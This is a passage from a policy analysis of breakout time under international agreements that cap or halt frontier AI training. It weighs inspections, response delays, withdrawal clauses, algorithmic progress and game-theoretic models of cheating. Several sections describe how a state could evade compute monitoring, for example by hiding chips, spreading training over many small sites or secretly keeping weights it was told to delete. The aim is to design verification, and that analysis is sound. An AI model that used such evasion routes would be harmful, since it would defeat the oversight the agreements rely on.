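Scher and colleagues also provide for challenge inspections, which a state can request at a site it suspects. They modelled these on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the inspected state up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. That is more than a quarter of a 17-day run. The Iran deal's 24-day procedure for suspicious sites would have outlasted the run. Governments have been reluctant to use challenge inspections, and no state requested one in the first 25 years of the chemical weapons treaty.

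### Deciding and acting

Governments can take far longer to decide than their agreements allow. The Iran deal's complaint procedure could bring back UN sanctions in 65 days, but they did not return until September 2025, more than six years after the IAEA confirmed the first violation. The United States had left the deal a year before Iran broke its limits, so the European governments had reasons to hesitate that would not apply in every case. Those reasons were political, and better inspections would not have removed them.

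A long breakout time gives other states the chance to act, but they may not take it. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Other states had nearly four years, with no doubt about where North Korea was heading, but the UN Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006.

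Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would start as the only members of the council that governs the treaty. The council could take new decisions only if both agreed, so it could act against a third country but never against either of them. If either country broke out, the other would have to decide alone how to respond. One government can decide faster than a council, as Israel did in 2007, but it may find it harder to get other countries to join in sanctions.

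Some responses work faster than others. Finke describes a favourable case in which each state holds keys to the others' AI infrastructure and could stop their development almost immediately by withholding them. But Finke assumes in the rest of the paper that no such system exists and that states comply mainly to protect their reputations. Sanctions are slow. Iran had already been under other sanctions for years when the European Union stopped buying its oil in July 2012, and it accepted interim limits on its nuclear programme 16 months after that.

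These cases suggest a range for the response time. The fast column in the next table assumes a state uses sabotage or force, and the slow column assumes it relies on sanctions.

| Part | Fast response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 day, with inspectors living at the site | 30 days, with monthly visits |
| Confirm | 5 days, on the chemical weapons timetable | 24 days, on the Iran deal's timetable |
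| Decide | 7 days (assumed) | 65 days, on the Iran deal's timetable |
| Act | 3 days (assumed) | 16 months, as with Iranian oil |
| Total | 16 days | about 20 months |

The slow column still assumes that governments keep to the agreed procedure, which they did not do with Iran.

### Two breakouts under monthly inspections

Suppose inspectors visit a state's data centres every 30 days, in line with the IAEA's one-month goal for weapons-grade uranium.

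With a million chips, the compute stage lasts 17 days. A state that knows the inspection schedule can start the run when the inspectors leave and finish 13 days before they return. If it cannot predict the visits, there is a 57% chance that one falls during the run, but the other states must also respond before the run ends. On the fast timetable, they need 15 days after detection, so the inspectors would have to arrive in the first two days, which has about a one in 15 chance of happening.

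After the training run ends on day 17, the model still needs post-training to complete the breakout, which takes 40 days in the earlier examples. If the inspectors return on day 30 and can check the accounts, they should find 16.5 million chip-days missing. The other states would then have 27 days left, enough for the fast response. But by then the state has the weights and can copy them. An attack on one data centre would have stopped the breakout before day 17, but now the other states would have to stop the state from using any of its chips for post-training.

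**Ten thousand chips.** The compute stage lasts 4.5 years, so monthly inspections would mean about 55 visits during the run. If inspectors notice it at the first visit, less than 2% of the time has passed. Even quite poor inspections could work. If each visit had only a 10% chance of discovering the run, there would be an 8% chance that inspectors had missed it after two years, with two and a half years left. This calculation assumes that the visits are independent, but inspectors with a blind spot would miss the same thing every month.

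A state with 10,000 chips would probably not wait 4.5 years, though, because it could finish in about 14 months by making new chips, as the previous section showed. That leaves plenty of time for a fast response, but not for sanctions, which might need 20 months. If the agreement had also idled the chip factories, the breakout would take just under 20 months, about as long as sanctions might need. Only the agreement that dismantled the factories would leave a comfortable margin for sanctions.

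The test can also be reversed to find how many chips a state could keep. The following table shows the largest stock, in H100-equivalents, for which the compute stage alone would last as long as a given target, assuming the state cannot get more chips.

| Target | 5 × 10^25 FLOP needed | 5 × 10^26 FLOP needed | 5 × 10^27 FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14,000 | 140,000 | 1.4 million |
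| 1 year | 4,500 | 45,000 | 450,000 |
| 2 years | 2,300 | 23,000 | 230,000 |
| 3 years | 1,500 | 15,000 | 150,000 |

With the middle danger point, a target breakout time of one year would require China to give up about 98% of a stock of two million chips. The United States, with perhaps 14 million, would have to give up 99.7%.

### The lengths that writers have proposed

The September 2026 proposal for an AI pause calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years. The actual goal is one year, which should be enough for "somewhat sluggish human institutions to react", and the rest is a margin for error. The proposal argues that it is better to plan for three years and get one than to plan for one year and get four months.

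The author admits that a year is somewhat arbitrary and defends it by noting that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. This is a weak reason, because governments can call an emergency meeting within days. The record of sanctions is a better guide. Sanctions on Iranian oil took more than a year to produce an agreement, so a one-year breakout time would probably leave other states to choose between using force and letting the breakout succeed. Planning for a breakout time of two or three years would allow time for economic pressure if the estimate turned out to be right.

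The margin for error is probably too small. It allows for a breakout three times as fast as planned, but the estimate of the FLOP needed could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose negotiators believe that the danger point is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and limit a state to 15,000 chips so that the compute stage would take three years. If the danger point is really 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that stage would take under four months. The margin is more useful when most of the breakout time consists of rebuilding factories and data centres, because that time doesn't depend on the danger point.

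The proposal would also be hard to apply in 2026. Its author guesses that, at the current pace, the industry is one to two years from AI that can improve itself without human help. A pause at today's frontier that left every chip in place would therefore fall short of the minimum breakout time from the start, so the author would delete the weights of at least the strongest models, including GPT-6.

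### Notice periods and lawful withdrawal

A state can also leave an agreement openly. Many arms control treaties let a member withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, as long as it gives notice. Once the notice period ends, the state may legally do what the agreement had forbidden. The other states know in advance when this breakout could begin, so they need no time to detect or confirm it and can use the notice period to decide and act.

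A withdrawing state can also use the notice period to prepare. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was ending the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. Its navy spent the two-year notice period designing battleships nearly twice the permitted size. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it was leaving a treaty limiting missile defences, and it broke ground on new missile silos in Alaska within days of the notice expiring.

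| Treaty | Notice | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan, 1934 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2001 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody |
| New START (nuclear arms) | 3 months | Nobody; Russia suspended its participation instead |

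Finke gives the notice period for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty's Article X says three. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal just before the three months were up. In 2003 it resumed the withdrawal and announced that only one day of the old notice remained. Many states, including the United States, do not recognise the withdrawal, but their position did not delay North Korea's nuclear weapons programme.

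For an agreement that caps training runs, Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving. The recommendation is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead, so the notice should be about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, which was about four months. Finke adds that this is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau.

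This argument sets an upper limit on the notice period. If it were longer than four months, a law-abiding member could still be waiting when the outsider started training. The response-time test sets a lower limit, since the other members want enough warning to respond. The two limits can conflict. Under a cap that leaves a million chips in place, a state that had prepared lawfully could have a dangerous model 57 days after its notice ran out, or about six months after it announced its withdrawal. That would be enough time for a fast response but far too little for sanctions.

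The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state has to give up its chip clusters. This protects the remaining members much better, but it might make states less willing to join. Finke argues that a state which sees no lawful way out is more likely to violate the agreement, and that signatories will probably want a plausible exit because their view of AI may change quickly. If every country able to develop frontier AI joined, Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause, because there would be no outsider to race against.

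An expiry date raises the same problem. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, with a two-year extension if the parties can't agree on conditions for relaxing it, but points out that developers who expect a time limit to lapse could use the last years to prepare. The other states would have five years' warning, but they would face a rival that was ready to start when the limit lapsed.

### Undeclared chips

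If a state uses chips it never declared, its breakout may be well under way before other states find out. They can respond only in the time that remains. If a hidden run takes two years and they discover it after 20 months, they have four months left.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that other states could find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder. Their main evidence comes from satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, but the building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with an array of cooling towers stands out. Sites with 1,000 chips use the same kind of cooling as hospitals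 and supermarkets.

Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In the available sample, it found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample is very small, and they acknowledge that their figure rests on this one study. The study shows that detection is possible at 10,000 chips, but not that it is impossible with fewer. Intelligence agencies may do better by combining satellite images with other sources.

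The estimate gets worse if a state is trying to hide, because Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They base a rough ceiling on Epoch AI's records, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could be no larger than that, but one of that size would finish the example run in 17 days.

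*Is a pause enforceable?* concludes from *How to Catch a GPU* that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This rule also needs a time limit, because a state can do any run on fewer chips if it is willing to wait. In a year, 10,000 chips can perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at the 35% share used in the earlier examples. If the other states want two years to find and stop a hidden site of that size, the danger point has to be at least 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the state could hide 100,000 chips, the danger point would have to be ten times higher.

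If the danger point is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 hidden chips would need 4.5 years to reach it, which passes the test, but 100,000 would need only five and a half months, which fails. The example of Grok 4 suggests that the true danger point is probably higher, which makes the hidden site somewhat less threatening. A danger point of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fail the test even for 10,000 chips. Satellites would then help little, and the other states would depend on whistleblowers and spies.

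**Many small sites.** A state might spread a training run over many sites, each too small to notice. MIRI studied this concern with a simulation based on published experiments and responds to it in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The draft treaty now requires owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing speed is under the limit. MIRI calculates that this change nearly doubles the cost of a secret network and requires it to use five times as many sites.

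A network able to train a frontier model would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians to set up and maintain each one. MIRI thinks it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician would talk. It also expects the initial count of chips to leave few available for such a network, and notes that a challenge inspection at one site could lead inspectors to the others. It concludes that a state would be highly unlikely to keep the operation secret.

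The argument about technicians is the strongest part of this reply. If each person had the invented 1% chance per year of exposing the project, a project with 1,000 technicians would almost certainly be exposed within a year, and a slow network would need to run for a long time. The simulation is less certain because it extrapolates to networks much larger than anyone has tried. MIRI also doesn't estimate how long detection would take, which the test requires.

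### Why hidden chips matter more under a strict halt

Hidden chips shorten the breakout time only if they give the state a quicker route than its declared chips, or add a lot to them. The following table shows the compute stage for the example run when a state combines hidden and declared chips.

| Declared chips | No hidden chips | 10,000 hidden | 100,000 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (training cap) | 17 days | 16 days | 15 days |
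| 10,000 (strict halt) | 4.5 years | 2.3 years | 5 months |

Under the cap, 100,000 hidden chips save the state a day or two, so it has little reason to hide them. Under the halt, the same chips shorten the compute stage by more than four years. They make up 9% of the state's total stock under the cap and 91% under the halt.

A strict halt therefore needs a much more accurate count of chips than a cap does. Suppose a state has two million chips and the agreement leaves it with 10,000, but inspectors miss 1% of the original stock. The state then has 30,000 chips, which shortens the compute stage from four and a half years to one and a half. Under a cap, missing 20,000 chips out of two million would change the compute stage by only a couple of hours.

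A halt that shut down all large sites would also make some of the search easier, because any such site found running would be a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when it begins, because none can go missing later. How well the halt works would then depend on the initial count.

Negotiators can allow for hidden chips by assuming that the state is hiding as many as it could. For the compute stage to last three years with a danger point of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the state can have at most 15,000 chips in total. If it could be hiding 10,000, the agreement can let it keep only about 5,000 declared chips. If it could be hiding 100,000, the compute stage would last less than six months even if the state gave up every declared chip.

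## Does the breakout time stay the same while an agreement is in force?

Breakout time usually gets shorter while an agreement lasts, even if every party complies. States may own more chips each year, and researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with fewer FLOP. Both changes shorten the training run, so an agreement that leaves enough time to respond when the parties sign it may not do so two years later.

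### More chips and better methods

The two effects multiply. If a state's chips quadruple in a year and the FLOP it needs fall to a third, its compute stage takes one-twelfth as long.

A state that keeps 45,000 H100-equivalents could finish the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. A training cap would allow its chips to double every six months, and the table assumes that they do, while the FLOP needed fall threefold a year. The table compares the cap with an agreement that freezes the number of chips and with one that also restricts research. The last column assumes that the research restriction slows the fall in the FLOP needed to 1.3-fold a year, an invented figure that allows for some secret work and some leaks.

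| Breakout begins | Chips double every six months | Chips frozen | Chips frozen, research restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 367 days | 367 days | 367 days |
| After 1 year | 31 days | 122 days | 283 days |
| After 2 years | 61 hours | 41 days | 217 days |
| After 3 years | 5 hours | 14 days | 167 days |

Each figure is for a state that uses only the chips and methods it has on the day it breaks out. If new chips kept arriving during the run, even the first run in the second column would take under eight months.

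The whole breakout shrinks proportionally less than the compute stage, because preparation and post-training stay the same length. If these take 60 and 40 days, as in the earlier examples, a breakout with growing chips would take 467 days at the start and about 100 days after three years. It would then get shorter only if people did the preparation and post-training faster, which better AI assistants might help them do.

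Six months is a fast doubling time for the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, doubling about every seven and a half months, while OpenAI's stock grew about fourfold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees weak signs that growth is still slowing, though these may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

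### How quickly do methods improve?

The FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls over time, but estimates of how fast differ widely. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, gives a factor of two to six. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from three to 60.

The rate at which methods improve is hard to measure because new models usually also use more FLOP. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two effects. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models. To estimate how much the score rises with extra FLOP alone, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. They attributed any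 improvement that extra FLOP could not explain to better methods.

The estimated yearly fall in the FLOP needed was fivefold for the first Llama models, fourfold for Llama 2 and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues don't know why the Llama 3.1 estimate is so different, and they trust it less. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The central estimate rose to ninefold when they used the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models.

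This uncertainty matters for an agreement that lasts several years. In the example with frozen chips, the year-long run would take 92 days after two years if the FLOP needed fell twofold a year, ten days if they fell sixfold a year, and three and a half hours if they fell fiftyfold a year.

Freezing chips might also slow the improvement in methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. They trained small models with well-known improvements removed one at a time and measured how much more computation the models needed. Together, these improvements accounted for a gain of less than tenfold, and others in the literature for less than another tenfold. The combined gain of less than a hundredfold is at most about 1.5-fold a year.

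Much of the remaining gain seems to appear only in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, at one level of quality and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extrapolate that it was 77 times as efficient at the scale of 2017's training runs. Methods may therefore have improved so quickly partly because developers kept making their runs larger.

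If that is right, the frozen-chips column in the table is too pessimistic. At 1.5-fold a year, the run would still take 163 days after two years. But the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), so the results for large models are extrapolations. A breakout is also a large run, so a method that works best at scale would help it. Under a low cap, though, researchers could not lawfully have found out which methods those were.

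### How a paused leader loses time in Gan's model

In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI during the pause but still add chips. A follower that cheats makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader already knows. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month:

follower's monthly progress = own research + 10.6% × remaining gap

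At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to learn from the leader and covers the last stretch mostly through its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader only six months ahead.

The effect is easiest to see if the follower's own research runs at a constant speed:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ d

Here d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If u is 4 and d is 13.4%, the follower catches up in 12 months. Without diffusion, u would be close to zero, and the follower would take as many months to catch up as it was behind.

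In the full model, the follower's chips double every six months. Quadrupling them only doubles its pace of research, so its research capacity doubles every year. It catches up in 8.61 months if it starts cheating a year into the pause, and in 5.74 months if it starts after two years. The catch-up time falls more slowly than research capacity grows because diffusion doesn't depend on chips.

Inspectors would have to look at the growth in chips to see that the leader has less time to respond, because the two countries' models have not changed and the gap in capability between them is the same as on the first day of the agreement.

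### From a shorter window to a last date

A shorter catch-up time makes an agreement more expensive to monitor. Suppose inspectors discover secret work at an average rate of m findings a month, and the leader's response window is w months. The chance that they discover it in time is:

chance of discovery = 1 − e^(−m × w)

The chance depends only on the inspectors' rate m multiplied by the window w, so if the window halves, inspectors must work at twice the rate to keep the same chance.

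The chance of discovery needed to deter cheating depends on what each country stands to gain. Gan gives each outcome a value: 2.5 for a country when both comply, 3.2 for one that cheats undetected, and 1.0 when both race. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheating country gets 1.0. At a 32% chance of discovery, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying. Above that, complying is the better choice.

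At the start, when the window is 12 months, this takes 0.0319 findings a month, or about one every 31 months. After two years, it takes 0.0667 a month, or one every 15 months.

Each country gains 1.5 more from complying than from racing, but monitoring reduces its payoff by 27 for every finding per month, so neither will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, the window has to be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause, and after that at least one country would do better to refuse the agreement.

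Even at the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, inspectors would have to work at six times the rate, which at the start of the pause is already more than three times what either country would pay for.

### What moves the date

The last date, month 18.9, depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table shows how it changes when Gan varies one assumption at a time.

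| Change | Last month in which both countries would accept the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower gets 61% of its progress from diffusion | 8.0 |
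| The follower gets 41% of its progress from diffusion | 2.5 |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader | Never |

Slower chip growth would move the date the other way. If chips doubled every nine months, which is closer to Epoch AI's global figures, the same equations would put the last date at about month 27.

Breakout time is shorter when rivals are more alike. A follower that has chips equal to the leader's but is six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, neither country would pay for that much monitoring. At half that cost, the agreement would need a window of only 3.45 months, so the two countries could at least start it.

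If the two countries are equally capable, a country that cheats moves ahead at once, and how long the agreement lasts depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement never works at the baseline cost. If the lead must be 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

The baseline probably overstates the difference between the United States and China. Gan notes that the follower's own research goes only as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's chips. By Epoch AI's count, China has about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States. In the model, that would make China's own research about 37% as fast as the leader's, and the last date would fall between months 2.5 and 8. This assumes that both countries could use their chips equally well, which is doubtful for chips spread over many companies.

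### How far to trust the result

Month 18.9 illustrates how the model works and is not a forecast of how long a real agreement could last. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is also a chosen number. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The 81% share for diffusion is calculated from those figures, and nobody has measured it.

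The date also depends on the earlier assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If only finishing first mattered, a follower that broke out and still finished second would gain nothing decisive, and the last date would mean little.

Each calculation covers a single review date. It leaves out repeated renewals, which Gan thinks could make cooperation easier, and false alarms, which could make it harder. It also treats the growth in chips as fixed, although companies might buy fewer during a pause if they had less use for them.

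The last date is less sensitive to the length of the full-speed path from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists. When Gan doubles that length, the date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1. The general conclusion that the window shrinks requires only that the follower's own research matters and that more chips speed it up. Both assumptions are easy to accept, but the model provides little basis for preferring month 19 to month 9 or month 30.

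### What a halt changes

In this model, the follower's catch-up time changes because chip stocks grow, so a halt that stopped chip production would keep it constant. If neither country's chip stock grew after the first day of the pause, Gan's equations would put the catch-up time at about 15 months, more than twice the window the agreement needs at the baseline cost.

The breakout time stays the same only if the methods available to a country also stay the same. In the model, a country that complies makes no progress of any kind. In practice, academics may publish useful results during a pause, or a company's unpublished methods may leak. A halt on production prevents neither.

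Better methods shorten the breakout time by more under a strict halt than under a cap, because it is longer under a halt to begin with. Under a cap, a state with a million chips needs 117 days to break out. A year later, if its chips have quadrupled and the FLOP needed has fallen threefold, it needs about 101 days. Under a halt that leaves a state with 10,000 chips, the compute stage initially takes 4.5 years. If the FLOP needed falls threefold each year, this stage shrinks to 18 months after one year and six months after two.

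The compute stage is still longer under the halt than under the cap, and the ratio of the two lengths grows. If the compute stock under the cap quadruples each year while the smaller stock under the halt stays frozen, the run under the halt takes 100 times as long as the run under the cap at the start and 1,600 times as long after two years.

A cheating state can also finish sooner by waiting to start training. If methods improve threefold a year and the state with 10,000 chips can get hold of them, it could wait about 17 months, train for 11, and finish in about 2.4 years, instead of the 4.5 it would need if it started immediately. For most of that time, inspectors would find nothing wrong with its chips. If research restrictions held the improvement to 1.3-fold a year, waiting would save only about three weeks.

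### The AI Futures Model with computing frozen

The AI Futures Project has a forecasting model that estimates how much a freeze on computing growth would slow AI research as a whole. In a run with one of its forecasters' settings, AI automates coding in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. If the computing available for experiments and training stops growing at the start of 2027, AI automates coding in 2039 instead, and superintelligence follows more than five years later.

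The delay depends heavily on the date of the freeze. If growth stops at the start of 2029, automated coding arrives in March 2031, only about a year late. The step to superintelligence then takes about four years, still three times as long as without the freeze. A freeze stops new chips but leaves researchers with those they already have, and by 2029 they would have many more chips and less work left to do.

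The estimate assumes that ten times as much computing for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as effective, a figure based on interviews and surveys. Computing for experiments has been roughly tripling each year, and the research workforce roughly doubling. On these figures, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from computing and the rest from people. Without new chips, methods would keep improving, but at a rate that falls further and further below the forecast without a freeze.

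This run describes open research around the world under a freeze on computing, so its nine-year delay is not a breakout time. It suggests that a production halt would slow the improvement in methods as well as the growth in chips, in line with the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. The forecast and the experiments are very different kinds of evidence, and the forecast depends mostly on opinions about how useful extra computing is.

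Plan A favours letting AI improve through more computing rather than better methods, partly because a secret project can use a leaked method but cannot use another country's data centres. Its agreement would therefore let chip stocks grow, which shortens the window in Gan's model. Negotiators who let AI progress at all would have to choose between the risk of leaked methods and a shorter window.

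### Lowering the limits on a schedule

An agreement can compensate for better methods by tightening its limits over time. Under a training cap, the FLOP needed for a dangerous model could fall below the cap, which would make the run lawful. If a dangerous model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP when the parties sign and the cap is 10^24, an unchanged cap would protect them for 5.7 years if the FLOP needed fell threefold each year, and for 3.5 years if it fell sixfold.

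Lowering the cap keeps the dangerous run illegal, but the parties have to cut the number of chips to keep the breakout time constant. If the FLOP needed for the run fall threefold a year, a state that could start with 45,000 chips under a limit based on a one-year compute stage could keep only 15,000 after a year and 5,000 after two. If the FLOP needed fall sixfold a year, the limit after two years would be 1,250.

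Hidden chips would use up this allowance. If a state might be hiding 10,000 chips, no cut in its declared chips could keep the compute stage at one year or more for two full years, even at the threefold rate. The parties would then have to find the hidden chips or slow the research.

Barnett points out that inspectors would also have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a group of 16 completes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If the computing needed for the example run fell threefold each year, the run would shrink to that size in about seven years. If it fell sixfold each year, that would take a little over four. Eventually a single consumer graphics card might be enough for the run, and Barnett thinks limits on computing would then probably become unworkable.

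If each cut to the limits requires a new decision, a state that wants to keep its chips can block it, and the breakout time keeps falling. The agreement could instead lower the limits automatically each year unless the parties agree to skip a cut. The parties would still have to guess the rate in advance, and the estimates, from 1.5-fold to sixfold a year, imply very different schedules.

### Restricting research and deleting weights

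Slowing the improvement in methods would make the scheduled cuts smaller. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm that a state had no classified research programme, because even a state without one might refuse to let them into military sites.

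AI that can do research would weaken these restrictions further. Inspectors can interview people to find out what they are doing, but a government could run many copies of a capable model without hiring anyone. Such a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Inspectors would then have to check what small clusters were running, as well as whether they were being used for training.

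The September 2026 proposal for a pause would also delete the strongest models, but inspectors cannot confirm the deletion. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem for several reasons. Developers train a large model with many copies of the weights on different chips, and they save more copies during training. The weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even secure hardware might leak the weights, and the developer could extract them much more easily than an outsider could.

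A state planning a breakout is the one most likely to keep copies of models it was required to delete, so analysts who calculate a breakout time should assume that a state still has every model it has ever trained. Deletion may still be worth requiring, since it would stop companies from using the models openly and make it harder for ordinary staff to access them.

### Regular reviews and matched safety research

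An agreement could also tighten its inspections as the breakout time shrinks. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, so discovering a secret programme after ten months is soon enough. If the programme begins a year later, the follower needs only 8.61 months, and ten months is too late. The agreement could set a new detection deadline at each review, or the parties could schedule an earlier end to the pause.

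On the baseline figures, reviews every six months would have to raise the rate of findings from 0.0319 a month at the start to 0.0374 at month 6, 0.0445 at month 12 and 0.0539 at month 18. The next increase, to 0.0667 at month 24, would cost more than the countries are willing to pay.

The leading country could lengthen the follower's catch-up time on its own by protecting its methods better. If diffusion were half as fast, the follower would need 14.9 months instead of 12 to catch up, measured from the start of the pause. Halving the growth in the follower's research capacity would add only 1.3 months. These figures don't account for what the measures would cost or whether they would work.

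Finally, Gan suggests that both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. This would make cooperation safer, so cheating would be less tempting and both countries would pay more for monitoring, but it would not lengthen the follower's catch-up time. In the model, the commitment reduces the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%.

Gan then applies a cut of that size to the risk assumed in the agreement game, lowering it from 10% to 6.8%. The window the countries need shrinks from 6.89 months to 5.44, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Checking the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but there would still be a gain if that cost rose by less than 27%. If the countries could lower the risk to 5%, the agreement would last until month 29.2, which is still less than half of the five-year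 pause in Plan A.

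## Can a longer breakout time make an agreement less stable?

A longer breakout time gives other states more time to respond, but the measures that lengthen it can also weaken their response. A state that answers a violation by restarting its own AI programme will restart slowly if the agreement has taken away most of its chips. It therefore has to worry about how far ahead the cheater will be, as well as how long the breakout will take.

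Breakout time in the usual sense is absolute, because it counts only the cheater's own progress. The relative breakout time, or lead, is the time between the cheater reaching the danger point and the responding state reaching it:

lead = head start + responder's breakout time − cheater's breakout time

The head start is the time between the cheater's decision and the responder's, so it includes the time needed to detect and confirm the cheating. Suppose an agreement raises the cheater's breakout time from one month to 12 and the responder's from one month to 24. Other states gain 11 months to stop the cheater. If they fail, the cheater's lead is a year longer than it would have been without the agreement.

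The objection applies only if states respond by restarting. A government that relies on sanctions, sabotage or an air strike needs few AI chips of its own. In Gan's model, the leading country responds by restarting, so a slow restart shortens how long the agreement works.

### Rebuilding in a disarmed world

Nuclear strategists had this argument about disarmament decades ago. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), Thomas Schelling, who helped found modern arms control, described a new approach of treating deterrence as the foundation of security and strengthening each side's ability to retaliate.

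A state without weapons can retaliate only after it has rebuilt them. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that a treaty cannot remove the ability to rearm and can only lengthen the time between the decision to rearm and having finished weapons. Disarmament would last only if a state could fall behind in a rearmament race without too much harm, because it could then react calmly to ambiguous evidence of cheating. Destroying the weapons factories might happen to produce this condition, but Schelling thought negotiators should aim for it deliberately, by keeping the parties equally ready to rearm.

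He was more pessimistic in a 2009 essay, *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* He described a dozen or so countries with plans to rebuild nuclear weapons at short notice, which they would practise carrying out while preparing to attack each other's facilities. Any serious crisis could start a race, and the first state with a few bombs could use them, or threaten to, before the others finished. Schelling doubted that this would be safer than a world in which some states kept secure arsenals.

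The American journalist Jonathan Schell started from the same fact in *The Abolition* (1984) and drew the opposite conclusion. If every former nuclear power can rebuild its weapons, a cheater must expect retaliation, so the ability to rebuild can deter cheating. Schell wanted states to agree on how ready each could be to rearm. He would also have allowed defences against nuclear attack, which might stop a few hidden weapons even if they could never stop a full arsenal.

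Schell claimed that an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons would hold because each nation would know that "a breakdown of the agreement would be to no one's advantage". In a hostile review in The New York Review of Books, the reviewer quoted this claim and complained that Schell gave no guidance on how the superpowers would ever reach such an agreement. Schell kept to the idea in a later book, *The Seventh Decade*, where he called the surviving knowledge of how to build the weapons the "bomb in the mind" and described it as "as much a source of reassurance as it would be a danger". But in *The Power of Abolition* he asks whether abolition could include rivals and even enemies, or only nations that already live in harmony.

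The two men agreed that states would keep the ability to rebuild, but disagreed about whether it would survive an attack by the first state to cheat. Schell's deterrence works if the cheater's first few bombs cannot destroy the other states' factories and laboratories. If they can, every state has a reason to go first, and a long rebuilding time strengthens that reason because the factories stay exposed for longer. Large data centres would be exposed in the same way, since they are easy to find and hard to protect.

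### Two states with equal chips

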